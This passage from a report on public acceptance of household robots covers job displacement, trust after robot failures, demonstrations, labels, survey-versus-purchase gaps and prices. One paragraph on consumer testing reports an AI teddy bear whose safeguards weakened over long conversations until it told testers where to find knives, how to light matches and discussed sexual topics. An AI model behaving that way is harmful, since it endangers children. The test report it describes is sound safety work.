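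There is little sign that the anger lasted. Duolingo (2025) reported revenue growth of 41% for the following quarter, the same as before. User and revenue growth were much slower in 2026, but the company had by then chosen to attract users at the expense of short-term income, as Sriram reported for Reuters. The share of users who stayed, which a lasting boycott would have lowered, reached a record 84% in the second quarter, according to Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* (2026). User growth was speeding up again by the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). These figures leave out people who never tried the app because of the memo, but only a very large number of them would change this conclusion.

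Other firms have since gone further. EMARKETER's *AI-first strategies risk backlash amid job loss fears* lists Block, a payments company that announced in February 2026 that it would lay off 4,000 people, about half its workforce, to reorganise around AI. The article warns that "AI-first" brands may face a backlash but offers no evidence of lost sales. There is no comparable case from a maker of household robots, and a boycott of one would be hard to detect because these companies have few customers.

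### Cleaners, carers and remote operators

In the cases above, the company employed the people who lost work, but a household robot often displaces someone who works for the buyer. A family that replaces its cleaner with a robot has in effect laid someone off, but it makes no announcement and nobody can boycott it. The buyer may feel guilt instead of anger.

The International Labour Organization estimates that about 76 million people worldwide are domestic workers. Roughly three-quarters are women, and about eight in ten work informally, often without a contract or a right to unemployment benefit. These informal workers would have little protection if their clients replaced them with robots. Researchers studying home robots have mostly interviewed owners and possible buyers, so much less is known about what cleaners think. Cleaners would probably find it as hard to object to a robot as nannies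 find it to object to their employers' cameras.

Care workers have more experience of robots, though mainly in institutions. The anthropologist James Wright, who did fieldwork in a Japanese care home for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), watched staff give up a lifting robot within days because wheeling it between rooms took time away from residents. They complained that it made more work, not that it would replace them. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021) that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff. Japan is short of carers, so the result may not apply to cleaners in a city where many people are looking for work.

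Teleoperation changes the question again, because a person still does the work. If an operator controls one robot at a time, then

paid hours per home = hours the robot takes × share of that time under human control

If a cleaner needs two hours for a job and a slow robot needs four, an operator who controls the robot throughout works four paid hours. The robot reduces paid hours only when the operator is in control for less than half the time. Early robots like these could therefore increase paid work while moving it from the cleaner to somebody else. The operator avoids the bus journey and the cleaning chemicals, but needs different skills. Because Tau trains its models on recordings of its operators' work, the operators are also helping to reduce the need for operators.

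Some of the jobs that robots create could go to people who cannot do the jobs that robots replace. At the Avatar Robot Café in Tokyo, people with severe disabilities serve customers by controlling robots from home. Such jobs would not help a cleaner who loses clients to robots unless she gets one of them.

The location of a robot's remote operators could strongly affect public opinion. If a company such as 1X moved its American operators abroad, it would pay lower wages, but it would also be offshoring housework. Granulo and colleagues' results on offshoring suggest that customers would object to this more than to automation. Video of the home would also go to another country, so buyers who do not care about the cleaner's job might still object.

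### The citizen and the buyer

Only 21% of Americans in YouGov's January 2025 poll named job losses as a worry about household robots, the lowest share for any concern listed. About three months later, 56% told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities. Some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Quinnipiac asked for a prediction about the country, which people can make without being troubled by it. YouGov asked about a machine in the respondent's own home and listed job losses alongside more personal worries such as cost. YouGov's figure is also old and may have risen since, along with the fear of job losses in general.

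A more important reason is that most households do their own cleaning, so a robot would replace unpaid work. This would make job losses a minor concern even for people who care a lot about other workers. Wealthier households are more likely to employ a cleaner and better able to afford a humanoid. A cleaner with 15 weekly clients would lose about 7% of her income if one of them replaced her with a robot. YouGov does not report whether people who employ cleaners worry more about job losses, though their buying decisions would affect domestic workers most.

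People also tend to overstate how much their principles affect their spending. Abel and Johnson gave people the beginning of a story written by AI, told only some of them that AI had written it, and let them give up money or time to read the end. Stuff reports that almost 40% said afterwards they would have paid less for a story by AI than for one by a human, but the label did not reduce what people gave up. A story costs much less than a robot, and participants did not see an author losing a job, so the experiment is better evidence that people's statements and spending differ than of how much they would differ for home robots.

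Refusing to buy a robot does little to protect jobs, because the maker sells it to someone else, and the buyer gives up a clean floor or a cheaper service. A law or a public programme spreads the cost and covers every worker, so a person can reasonably want one and still buy the robot. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Magistro and colleagues found that retraining displaced workers was the most popular response to automation, and that what people had read about jobs and prices did not change which policies they supported. Makers of household robots may therefore encounter the fear of job losses in legislation before it has much effect on their sales.

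## How trust is built, lost and repaired

People who buy a home robot or a smart speaker start with an impression of it and adjust that impression as the device works or fails. After a failure, they either rely on it again or give up on it. The psychological study *More Than a Feeling* distinguishes a general readiness to trust machines, the trust people form in a particular machine before using it, and the trust that changes as they use it.

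### First impressions and early use

A robot's performance predicts people's trust in it better than any other characteristic of the robot or its user. This finding comes from a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues of 69 studies and 7,769 people, cited in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). People's general readiness to trust explained only about 5% of the variance in their trust in a robot (r = 0.22).

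Owners of kitchen robots seem to judge them on more than performance. *What Makes People Trust Robots?* (Nandi, 2026) describes a survey of 201 people in China that linked trust in cooking robots to four factors: competence, empathy, reciprocity and assurance. Competence is the reasoned part of trust, and empathy is the emotional part. Reciprocity is the sense that person and machine both gain from working together. Assurance comes from institutional protections, such as regulation or a guarantee, and is missing from the usual model of trustworthiness, which covers ability, benevolence and integrity.

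The survey also tested a model in which people who trust the robot see less danger in it and so are readier to adopt it. But the effect may run the other way, with people trusting a robot because it seems safe. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* reviews earlier studies and finds that people trust a machine much less when they see danger in relying on it. It also argues that trust is needed only where there is some risk. By that argument, people need to trust a machine that handles hot oil, but not a fridge light. The survey's Chinese respondents came from online communities, so they may have been keener on cooking robots than most people.

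Trust can grow in early use even if the robot makes mistakes. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites a study in which people came to trust a small humanoid more over several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same. Professional dancers who worked with an erratic robot also came to trust it once they could anticipate its movements. An owner who knows that a robot vacuum always gets stuck under the same chair can move the chair.

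Owners may become attached to their robots. In a survey by Oliver Wyman, 47% of German users saw an individual personality in their household robot and 40% called it part of the family, though people who had stopped using their robots would have been less likely to give these answers. People may forgive a robot more readily when they are fond of it, but the survey did not test this.

### The first failure

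Trust falls most sharply the first time something goes wrong. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people, mostly students and university staff, solve six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place pieces. After the first puzzle, which went smoothly, participants rated their trust at 6.66 out of 7 on average. Their rating dropped to 5.69 after the robot's first failure, and two further failures changed it much less. An earlier study by Nesset and colleagues found the same pattern.

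The researchers also compared people who saw the same failure three times with people who saw three different failures. After the second failure, those who had seen different ones thought the robot less intelligent, but this difference had disappeared by the third. Trust did not differ reliably between the groups at either point. Only 18 people saw the same failure repeated, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

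Some failures cost more trust than others. For Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video they bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers counted confidence in the robot as positive and confidence in the coin as negative, giving a score from −5 to 5. The table shows how much the average score changed after the first video:

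| What the robot did | Change in score | Change if it then succeeded in the same video |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze, then gave up | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Threw away a reusable flask | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no mistake | | +1.31 |

Of the five failures, clumsiness and freezing did the most damage, and confidently doing the wrong thing did the least. The standard errors are about 0.7 to 0.9, however, and the evidence for differences among the failures is weak once the researchers correct for multiple tests. Of the people who saw the flask go into the bin, 42% thought the robot had succeeded.

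An owner would probably rank these failures differently. Viewers were betting on whether the robot would get a bottle into a bin, and the flask it threw away did not belong to them. In a kitchen, a robot that can't grip a bottle wastes a minute, but if it throws out the wrong object, the owner loses that object. The betting score measures belief in the robot's ability, which is only one part of trust.

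The evidence closest to home life concerns voice assistants. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) draws on 199 real failures collected from users, interviews with 12 people and a survey. Users lost the most trust when the assistant kept listening after they had finished speaking, which they considered a waste of time. They tended to blame themselves when it misread an ambiguous request, and they readily forgave it for activating by mistake, because that did not stop them from doing anything.

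This last result is a problem for privacy because a false activation is the failure that can send a family's conversation to a company's servers, yet it reduces trust in the company only slightly. Users judge a failure by how much it interrupts them, and a recording they don't know about doesn't interrupt them. Several of the researchers worked at Google, which makes a voice assistant, but the finding is unfavorable to the industry.

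Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, a brain study, that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes errors, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner. A lively face may lead people to expect more of the robot. Older people may be more tolerant of mistakes. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* cites research in which older people trusted robots that seemed intelligent but also valued some imperfection, which made the robots seem more authentic.

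### Apologies, explanations, promises and fixes

In the puzzle experiment, the robot responded to its failures in one of three ways. It carried on silently, it said something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked its partner to fix anything that needed fixing, or it explained exactly what had happened, apologised and corrected the mistake itself. After the robot dropped or misplaced a piece, people trusted it more if it gave either apology than if it stayed silent. The precise explanation with a fix was not reliably better than the vague apology. Neither helped after the robot froze for 15 seconds, perhaps because it had already started moving again and there was nothing left to fix. Participants knew beforehand that the robot could detect some of its mistakes, which may have made its silence look worse than it would in a cheap appliance.

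A robot's apology seems to restore people's liking for it more than their confidence in its competence. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks. Average trust, out of 100, was 65 at the start, 77 after a successful delivery and 57 after a failed one. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 66. Participants regained 44% of the lost trust in this task and 38% in a second task, where the robot counted bricks. Ratings of the robot's friendliness returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery may have happened without it.

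Promising to do better is risky. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which such a promise raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. Makers should therefore let a robot promise improvement only after an update has fixed the fault. According to a summary of the research in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), an apology that accepts blame works better than a denial, which can be worse than no response at all.

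However, findings about blame are mixed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which the most effective explanation attributed the failure to outside causes and the least effective attributed it to a lack of integrity. People may accept an outside cause as an explanation but resent it if it sounds like an excuse. If a robot vacuum reports that a cable blocked its brush, the owner can check, but the explanation would soon stop helping if the vacuum gave it for every failure.

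The timing of a robot's apology also affects whether it restores trust. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation led by a robot that had already made a mistake. Apologies and promises failed when the robot gave them straight after the mistake, but worked when it gave them while asking people to follow it again. By this logic, a kitchen robot that burnt dinner should apologise, or promise to do better, when someone next asks it to cook.

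Robots may repair trust most convincingly by doing the job properly. In the betting experiment, a robot that failed and then immediately succeeded scored about the same as one that succeeded without failing. Even among people who had first seen only a failure, two successful videos raised confidence above its starting point, without any apology. Their final score was still lower than everyone else's (3.88 against 4.58), but they had also seen one fewer success, so the gap may not be a lasting effect of the failure. Other experiments cited by Tabatabaei and colleagues found that robots restored more trust when they corrected their own mistakes without waiting for permission, and that even an imperfect attempt was better than doing nothing. But Baughan and colleagues note that people think less of a voice assistant that corrects itself when it has made no error.

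Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes, and found that no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after the third, according to the University of Michigan. People may then avoid relying on a robot and so never find out that it has improved. For example, someone who has gone back to using a broom won't notice that a software update has made their robot vacuum better.

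Real users often keep using a device after it fails. People in Baughan and colleagues' study commonly stopped for a short time giving the assistant the task it had failed at, kept using it for simple things such as playing music, and then tried the harder task again. Others settle permanently on a few safe commands, and some give up altogether. A device with several easy jobs therefore has an advantage over one with a single difficult job, such as a feeding robot, because people can keep using it for the easy jobs after a failure.

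### Does meeting a robot win people over?

People in the robot industry often argue that the public would like robots if they encountered them. The figures most often used to support this come from the 2014 Eurobarometer survey of 27,801 Europeans. Robohub reports that 82% of people who had used a robot viewed robots positively, compared with 60% of those who had not, and that 29% of users would buy one, compared with 7% of non-users.

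These gaps could exist even if using a robot never changed anyone's mind. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 640 have a positive view of robots and 360 do not, as in the survey. Suppose that 117 of the 640 have used a robot (18%), and 26 of the 360 (7%). Then

share of users who are positive = 117 / (117 + 26) = 82%

share of non-users who are positive = 523 / (523 + 334) = 61%

Self-selection can reproduce the published result almost exactly, with no effect of experience, if people who like robots are two and a half times as likely to have used one. That is plausible, since they are the ones who buy robot vacuums and apply for jobs with robots. The purchase figures have a further problem. "Use" included use at home, so some of the experienced group had experience because they had already bought a robot.

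Trends over time also can't show whether using robots makes people approve of them more. Between 2012 and 2014, the share of Europeans who had used a robot rose from one in eight to one in seven, while approval of robots fell by six points. But even if experience caused the whole 22-point approval gap between users and non-users, the extra users would have raised approval by only about 0.4 points, too little to notice.

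*People Don't Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey in which 78% of people were fairly negative about humanoids. Of the few who had met one, 88% had a good experience, and this group was nearly three times as interested in buying one as people who knew humanoids only from films or television. The post doesn't name the pollster or give the sample size. The two percentages measure different things, since someone can enjoy a demonstration at a trade fair and still not want the robot at home. Self-selection is probably strong too, because few people meet a humanoid by accident. The same applies to Hexagon's finding, reported in TechRadar's *Ask people if they want to be cared for by a robot*, that willingness to have a robot at home grows with real-life exposure.

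In summer 2025, the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation in Massachusetts, surveyed people in a shopping mall before and after they drove Spot, a four-legged robot. They drove it through a course made up as a factory, a home, a hospital or a disaster site. Of about 10,000 visitors, roughly 1,000 drove Spot and answered both sets of questions. Afterwards, they were more comfortable with meeting a robot in all five places the survey asked about, including the home, and the effects were small to moderate. They also thought Spot better suited to every setting, and their ratings rose most for homes, offices and hospitals, where they had been most doubtful.

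The gains are good evidence that a few minutes with a robot can change how people feel that day. They do not show how the nine in ten visitors who did not take part would have responded. No comparison group answered the questions twice without driving, so the gains may partly reflect a wish to please the friendly staff. Driving a robot also differs from living with one that decides for itself where to go. The share who wanted a robot for entertainment or play rose from 7.5% to 19.4%, perhaps because driving led people to see Spot partly as a toy. The institute, which builds robots itself, leaves open whether the change lasts.

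The institute could have run a stricter test at little cost. It could have randomly chosen half of the people who wanted to drive and let them do so, shown the other half its display of robots instead, and questioned both groups a month later. Any difference between the groups' answers would have been due to driving.

Live demonstrations may matter most for people who have to approve a robot on behalf of others. *Into the Wild* (2025), an account of placing social robots in public buildings, describes demonstrations as essential for overcoming initial doubts among the people involved, though this is the researchers' impression rather than a measured result. Familiarity does less to overcome resistance to price. Consulting.us' *Consumers interested in home robots, but not willing to pay up yet* reports that even people who know about humanoids expect to pay $1,000 to $5,000, far below the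 $20,000 price of a NEO.

### Switches, tests and labels

Makers and governments can reduce how much an owner has to trust the maker, through a physical off switch or local processing. They can also give the owner a reason to trust the maker, through a test or a label.

A shutter over a camera is the simplest protection, because anyone in the room can see that it is closed. A microphone button with a red light is a little weaker, since the owner has to trust that the button cuts the power. For *Tangible Privacy* (2020), Ahmad, Farzan and colleagues interviewed people about being near other people's smart devices, and recommended physical controls that make it obvious when a sensor is off. But these controls protect only those who use them, and few smart speaker owners in earlier interviews used the privacy controls they had. Switching off the sensors also stops the device from working, so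 a robot with its cameras covered cannot fold laundry.

Local processing lets a device work without sending recordings away, but it needs a more powerful chip, and owners generally cannot check that the processing stays local. The manufacturer can also remove the option, as Amazon did on its speakers.

Independent testing is most valuable for faults that owners would otherwise discover too late. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, which included tests of toys with built-in chatbots. Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual practices in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations went on, so a parent who tried the bear briefly might have noticed nothing. FoloToy withdrew the toy, and OpenAI cut off the company's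 access to its models. FoloToy put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, after what it described as a safety review. Parents had little except the company's word that the repair had worked.

The United States has planned a label for a different risk, poor security. The Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary shield-shaped logo for consumer devices that meet government security criteria. It comes with a code that shoppers can scan to learn, for example, how long the maker will supply security updates. The Federal Communications Commission approved the mark in March 2024, and the White House launched it in January 2025. UL Solutions, the company chosen to run the program, withdrew in December 2025 after the commission opened an inquiry into the company's ties to China. No product had yet carried the mark. A presidential order of June 2025 told federal agencies to require the mark on the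 consumer devices they buy starting in January 2027, which would give manufacturers a reason to apply even if shoppers ignored it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets compulsory security rules for most products that connect to a network. From September 2026, makers must report security flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also provide secure default settings and, in most cases, at least five years of security updates. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Smart locks, security cameras, home voice assistants and talking toys face stricter checks than ordinary appliances. Compulsory rules protect buyers who don't read the packaging, but they give buyers less information for comparing products, because every product on sale should meet them.

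In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (2020), Johnson, Blythe and colleagues asked 3,000 people to choose between hypothetical cameras, televisions and other devices. Security labels made people more likely to choose a device and willing to pay more for it. The experiment showed people the label alongside a few other facts, whereas a shopper has to find it on a crowded box or web page and know what it means. The results therefore show how a label affects people who have noticed it, but not how many shoppers would notice it.

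A security label could also mislead buyers about other risks. A talking toy bear might be well protected against hackers but still tell a child how to light a match, and a secure camera might send everything it records to its maker. Shoppers could easily mistake a shield on the box for a general sign of safety, so the label would need to state which risks it covers.

### When trust is too high

Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what a machine can do. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes too little trust as leading to disuse, where people waste the robot's abilities, and too much as leading to misuse, where they rely on it for things it does badly. Most studies of acceptance treat a rise in trust as a success, although it may be dangerous if the robot is faulty.

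People sometimes obey robots they know are unreliable. In a 2016 experiment, Robinette and colleagues filled a corridor with artificial smoke, and all 26 participants followed a robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had just watched it navigate badly. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had a robot in a house make odd requests of its guests, such as throwing away somebody's unopened letters or pouring orange juice on a plant. People who had seen the robot malfunction rated it as less trustworthy, but were about as likely as other participants to do what it asked. Participants in such studies may obey partly because they want to help with the experiment, so these results probably overstate how obedient people would be at home.

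The right amount of supervision depends on the task as well as the robot. Let p be the chance that the robot does a job correctly, L the cost of a mistake that nobody notices, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose checking a robot's work takes 50 cents' worth of effort. If a vacuum misses a patch one time in five and each miss costs $1, the average loss is 20 cents, so it is not worth checking. A robot that sorts pills correctly 98% of the time is far more reliable, but if an unnoticed wrong dose costs $100, the average loss is $2 and someone should check every time. An owner who believes the pill robot is right 99.9% of the time will estimate the loss at 10 cents and stop checking.

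Too much trust in a robot is hard to correct once people stop watching it closely. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a review of workplace research, finds that people who trust a robot more give it more tasks and supervise it less, which may leave them less aware of what it is doing. They then see fewer of its mistakes and have less reason to lower their trust. Distrust can also persist, because people who avoid a robot do not see it improve.

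People also seem to regain trust on little evidence. In the betting experiment, 95% of participants backed the robot with at least moderate confidence after two successful videos. A robot that worked only half the time would still succeed twice in a row one time in four. Participants also did not know that a person was controlling the robot arm remotely, so they were partly judging that person's skill. Buyers who watch a polished video of a humanoid loading a dishwasher can make the same mistake.

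Makers can deliberately lower trust where it is too high by having the robot state its limits or show how confident it is in a particular result. Naderi and colleagues call this trust dampening. A pill robot could ask its owner to check only when two tablets are hard to tell apart. This would work only if the robot's confidence estimates were accurate. It would also regularly remind the owner that the robot can be wrong, which few manufacturers want to advertise.

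## From attitudes to purchases and continued use

Manufacturers need to know what people will buy and use, but studies of trust and attitudes mostly record what people say. *Intention–Behavior Relations* (Sheeran, 2002) combined ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intending to do something and doing it, which means intentions explain about 28% of the variance in behaviour. Many of the studies concerned health habits such as exercise, so the figure is only a rough guide to purchases.

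In the studies where Sheeran could separate the two kinds of error, typically 47% of people who intended to act did not, while only about 7% of people with no such intention acted anyway. A "no" in a survey should therefore be more reliable than a "yes". This rule is weaker for home devices, because people can acquire them without intending to. In a German survey of smart home users presented in *Smart Home 2026* (Rohleder, 2026), 22% said one reason they used a device was that somebody had given it to them, and 6% that their landlord had installed it.

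Changing people's intentions changes their behaviour by a smaller amount. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that had shifted people's intentions by an average d of 0.66. Behaviour shifted by 0.36, a little over half as much. If the same ratio held for the average aversion to AI that Zehnle and colleagues found (d = −0.21), the effect on behaviour would be about −0.11, too small for most shops to notice.

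Purchase intentions are a particularly poor guide to sales of humanoid robots. *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 2007) found that intentions predict sales better for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for non-durable ones, over short periods than long ones, and for particular brands than for whole categories. A poll about "a household robot" meets only the durable-goods condition.

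The wording of the question matters for the same reason. Davidson and Jaccard (1979) asked married women for their attitudes and checked over the next two years whether they used the contraceptive pill. The more closely the question matched the behaviour, the better the answer predicted it:

| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| The pill | 0.32 |
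| Using the pill | 0.53 |
| Using the pill in the next two years | 0.57 |

Most surveys of AI and robots ask questions like the first two. A person's opinion of how AI will affect society is about as loosely related to their decision to buy a robot vacuum as their opinion of birth control is to whether they take the pill.

### Using AI without approving of it

Gottfried and colleagues reported that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. The true rise may be larger than 16 points because the survey question changed. In 2024 Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, and in 2026 it asked everybody whether they ever use one. A person who had tried ChatGPT once and given up would have said yes to the first question and probably no to the second.

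Opinion did not improve as use grew. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both surveys, while the share who doubted the government's ability to regulate it rose from 62% to 67%.

Usefulness is the best-supported explanation. Among chatbot users, 61% said the tools helped their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. Enjoyment mattered less, since only 36% enjoyed using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, and 25% enjoyed them little or not at all. Venkatesh and colleagues had found that enjoyment mattered slightly more than usefulness among mobile internet users.

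Chatbots are also cheap to try. According to Bitkom's *Zahlungsbereitschaft für KI hat sich erhöht* (2026), a release from Germany's digital industry association, only 13% of Germans who use AI pay for it, and 49% rule out ever doing so. Someone with strong doubts about AI can try a chatbot and risk only a few minutes and some personal data.

Some people use AI because it is built into products they already have, but this explains little of the growth in chatbots. Sixty per cent of Americans read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, more than use any chatbot. But ChatGPT, which most people have to seek out, reached 44% of adults, while Copilot and Meta AI, which Microsoft and Meta have built into software that people already had, reached only 17% and 14%.

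Resignation is harder to establish, since Pew did not ask whether people use chatbots because they expect to lose their privacy anyway. Some of the 38% of employed adults who use chatbots for work may instead do so because their employer expects it.

These explanations apply to some home products more than others. A robot vacuum is useful but costs hundreds of dollars. Smart speakers are cheap but do much less than a chatbot. A humanoid robot currently costs as much as a car and does little without help.

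### Reasons for not using a device

Privacy is not the reason that American non-users of chatbots give most often. Pew asked them to rate five possible reasons, and Bitkom asked Germans without smart home devices to pick theirs from a longer list:

| Reason | Americans who do not use chatbots (major reason) | Germans who do not use smart home devices |
|---|---|---|
| No interest | 60% | 10% |
| Misuse of personal data | 54% | 40% |
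| Fear of hackers | Not asked | 59% |
| Inaccurate answers | 45% | Not asked |
| Too expensive | Not asked | 38% |
| Not knowing how, or too complicated | 29% | 22% |

The question format must explain part of the large gap between the two figures for lack of interest. Pew asked everyone about each reason in turn, whereas German respondents who had already named hackers and cost may have seen no need to add a lack of interest. The products differ too. People who don't want a chatbot can easily ignore it, while a connected lock or camera can worry even households that are keen to have one.

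"Not interested" is also vague, since it can mean that a person has no use for the product or sum up other objections. At least 14% of the American non-users named both lack of interest and privacy as major reasons, since the two shares add up to 114%. The gap between the two is narrower when minor reasons are included, with 83% citing lack of interest and 78% citing privacy. Two-thirds of non-users thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and reassurance about data would probably persuade few of them.

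An older German survey, Bitkom's *Haushaltsroboter erobern das Eigenheim* (2017), asked about household robots directly. Among people who did not want one, 37% said they did not want a robot doing their work, 33% saw no benefit and 17% lacked trust. Seeing no benefit, which Ram and Sheth would call a value barrier, was about twice as common as distrust.

### The price gap

Far more people like the idea of a home robot than would pay for one. Altman Solon's *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 American consumers. The firm, a consultancy to telecommunications, media and technology companies, ran the survey on its own account and published the results in November 2025, shortly after 1X opened orders for its NEO robot. Bitkom, whose members include companies that would sell such robots, commissioned the German figures for 2026.

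| | United States (Altman Solon) | Germany (Bitkom) |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the idea | 65% interested in an advanced home robot | 48% could imagine a humanoid at home |
| Would pay more than $5,000, or at least €5,000 | 31% | 28% |
| Would pay 10,000 or more in the local currency | About 5% | 5% |

The German prices come from Bitkom's *Humanoide Haushaltsroboter wären vielen mehrere Tausend Euro wert* (2026). Matta's *5.000 Euro für einen Roboter, den es noch gar nicht gibt* adds that a further 15% would pay less than €5,000. Respondents in the two countries gave nearly the same answers, but the surveys' sponsors drew opposite conclusions. Altman Solon called affordability the greatest barrier to adoption, while Rohleder, who heads Bitkom, thought it remarkable that anyone would pay €5,000 for a device that does not yet exist.

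In the American sample, at least 34% of people were interested but unwilling to pay more than $5,000, a quarter of NEO's price. Interest also seems soft because YouGov had found 38% interested ten months earlier with a plainer question. *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found that people asked hypothetically overstate what they would pay by about 21% on average. On that basis, a person willing to pay $20,000 would have told a pollster about $24,200.

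Altman Solon tried to work out what a robot's time is worth. Over half of its respondents (54%) expected a robot to save them six hours a week or less, and 61% would pay at most $14 for each hour saved. The yearly value is then

6 hours × $14 × 52 weeks = $4,368

Altman Solon calls this a conservative scenario and notes that it comes close to the $5,000 most people would pay. But it uses the top of both ranges, so it is a maximum for anyone who gave both answers. It is also an annual value, while the $5,000 is a one-time price. A robot that lasted three years would be worth about $13,000 to such a person, if it saved six hours every week.

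NEO fails this test whether bought or rented. At $20,000, it would take 4.6 years to pay for itself, not counting repairs. Renting it costs $5,988 a year, so it would have to save 8.2 hours a week. Tau's $60 weekly cleaning would have to save 4.3 hours, which is a lot for one visit. The calculation is more favorable for someone who already pays a cleaner more than $14 an hour. A survey of 1,300 people in Germany by GFU, a consumer electronics trade body, found that households already paying for cleaners, gardeners, carers or babysitters were especially open to robots. If these households are the early buyers, their robots will displace more paid work than robots in the average household would.

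That study, which GFU (2025) carried out with Oliver Wyman, also found that cost was the main worry about household robots (79%), followed by dependence on the machine (61%), privacy (59%) and injury or damage (56%). GFU and Oliver Wyman estimated that the price of a home android would fall from €35,000 to €15,000 by 2035, which would still be three times the price that 28% of Germans accept.

A high price does not rule out an early market, however. Five per cent of American households is more than six million, many times the number of humanoids any company can build in a year. Most of those households would not pay $20,000, but if a tenth did, they would buy over 600,000 robots. For the next few years, a company needs a small group of rich enthusiasts more than it needs public approval.

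### After the device comes home

Buying a device does not show lasting acceptance if the owner stops using it. *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017) reports why people refused to use or abandoned Karotz, a small rabbit-shaped robot that could talk, play the radio and read out news or the weather. The researchers placed 70 of the robots in people's homes for six months and collected their reasons through questionnaires and interviews.

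People's reasons for stopping changed with time. Those who stopped early tended to find the robot unenjoyable or difficult to use. Those who stopped later had got past these problems but found that the robot did nothing they needed, or that other devices did the same things better. De Graaf and colleagues concluded that a robot has to be fun and easy to use at first, and useful afterwards. Short trials mostly test the first requirement, so findings from videos, demonstrations and single laboratory sessions may not predict continued use.

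The researchers supplied the robots, so owners had not paid for them, and people who pay for a device may try harder to find a use for it. Karotz was also a weak product by current standards. Its rate of abandonment is therefore a poor guide to how many people would abandon a robot that can do the laundry, though the reasons for abandonment may well appear in the same order.

People are more likely to keep using smart speakers. Bentley and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Long-Term Use of Smart Speaker Assistants*, analysed 65,499 commands from 88 homes over an average of 110 days. Use did not fade as the novelty wore off, and households settled early into a few kinds of simple, everyday requests, such as playing music.

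Germans who live with connected devices seem content with them. In telephone interviews with 1,159 people for Bitkom's *Smart Home* (2026), 87% of users said the technology made life easier and 76% never wanted to live without it again. These figures exclude people who had tried such devices and given them up. Owners tolerated failures, and more than half had experienced at least one in the past year, usually because the internet connection dropped.

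None of the owners whose devices had failed blamed a hacker, although hacking was non-users' main fear. This is only mildly reassuring, because an intruder who wants to watch through a camera has good reason to keep it working.

### Distrust and other causes of failure

Several well-known home robots have failed commercially, but these failures may not reflect public rejection of the technology. If people avoided a product because they distrusted its microphone or camera, they should also have avoided rival products that raise the same worries.

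Jibo was a talking tabletop robot with a swivelling head and a round screen for a face. Its American maker raised more than $3 million from the public in 2014 but didn't deliver the robot until 2017, at $899. By then Amazon had been selling smart speakers for about three years, some for around $50, and they did most of what Jibo did. Jibo's maker ran out of money in 2018. In 2019 the robots announced that their servers would soon shut down, and some owners were upset to lose the robots. Jibo's late arrival, high price and limited usefulness explain its failure better than distrust does, since some owners grew attached to it and smart speakers sold well with the same always-on microphones.

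TIME put Jibo on the cover of its best inventions issue in 2017, but the award did not help the robot. TIME's *1X Neo* (2026) lists NEO among this year's best inventions.

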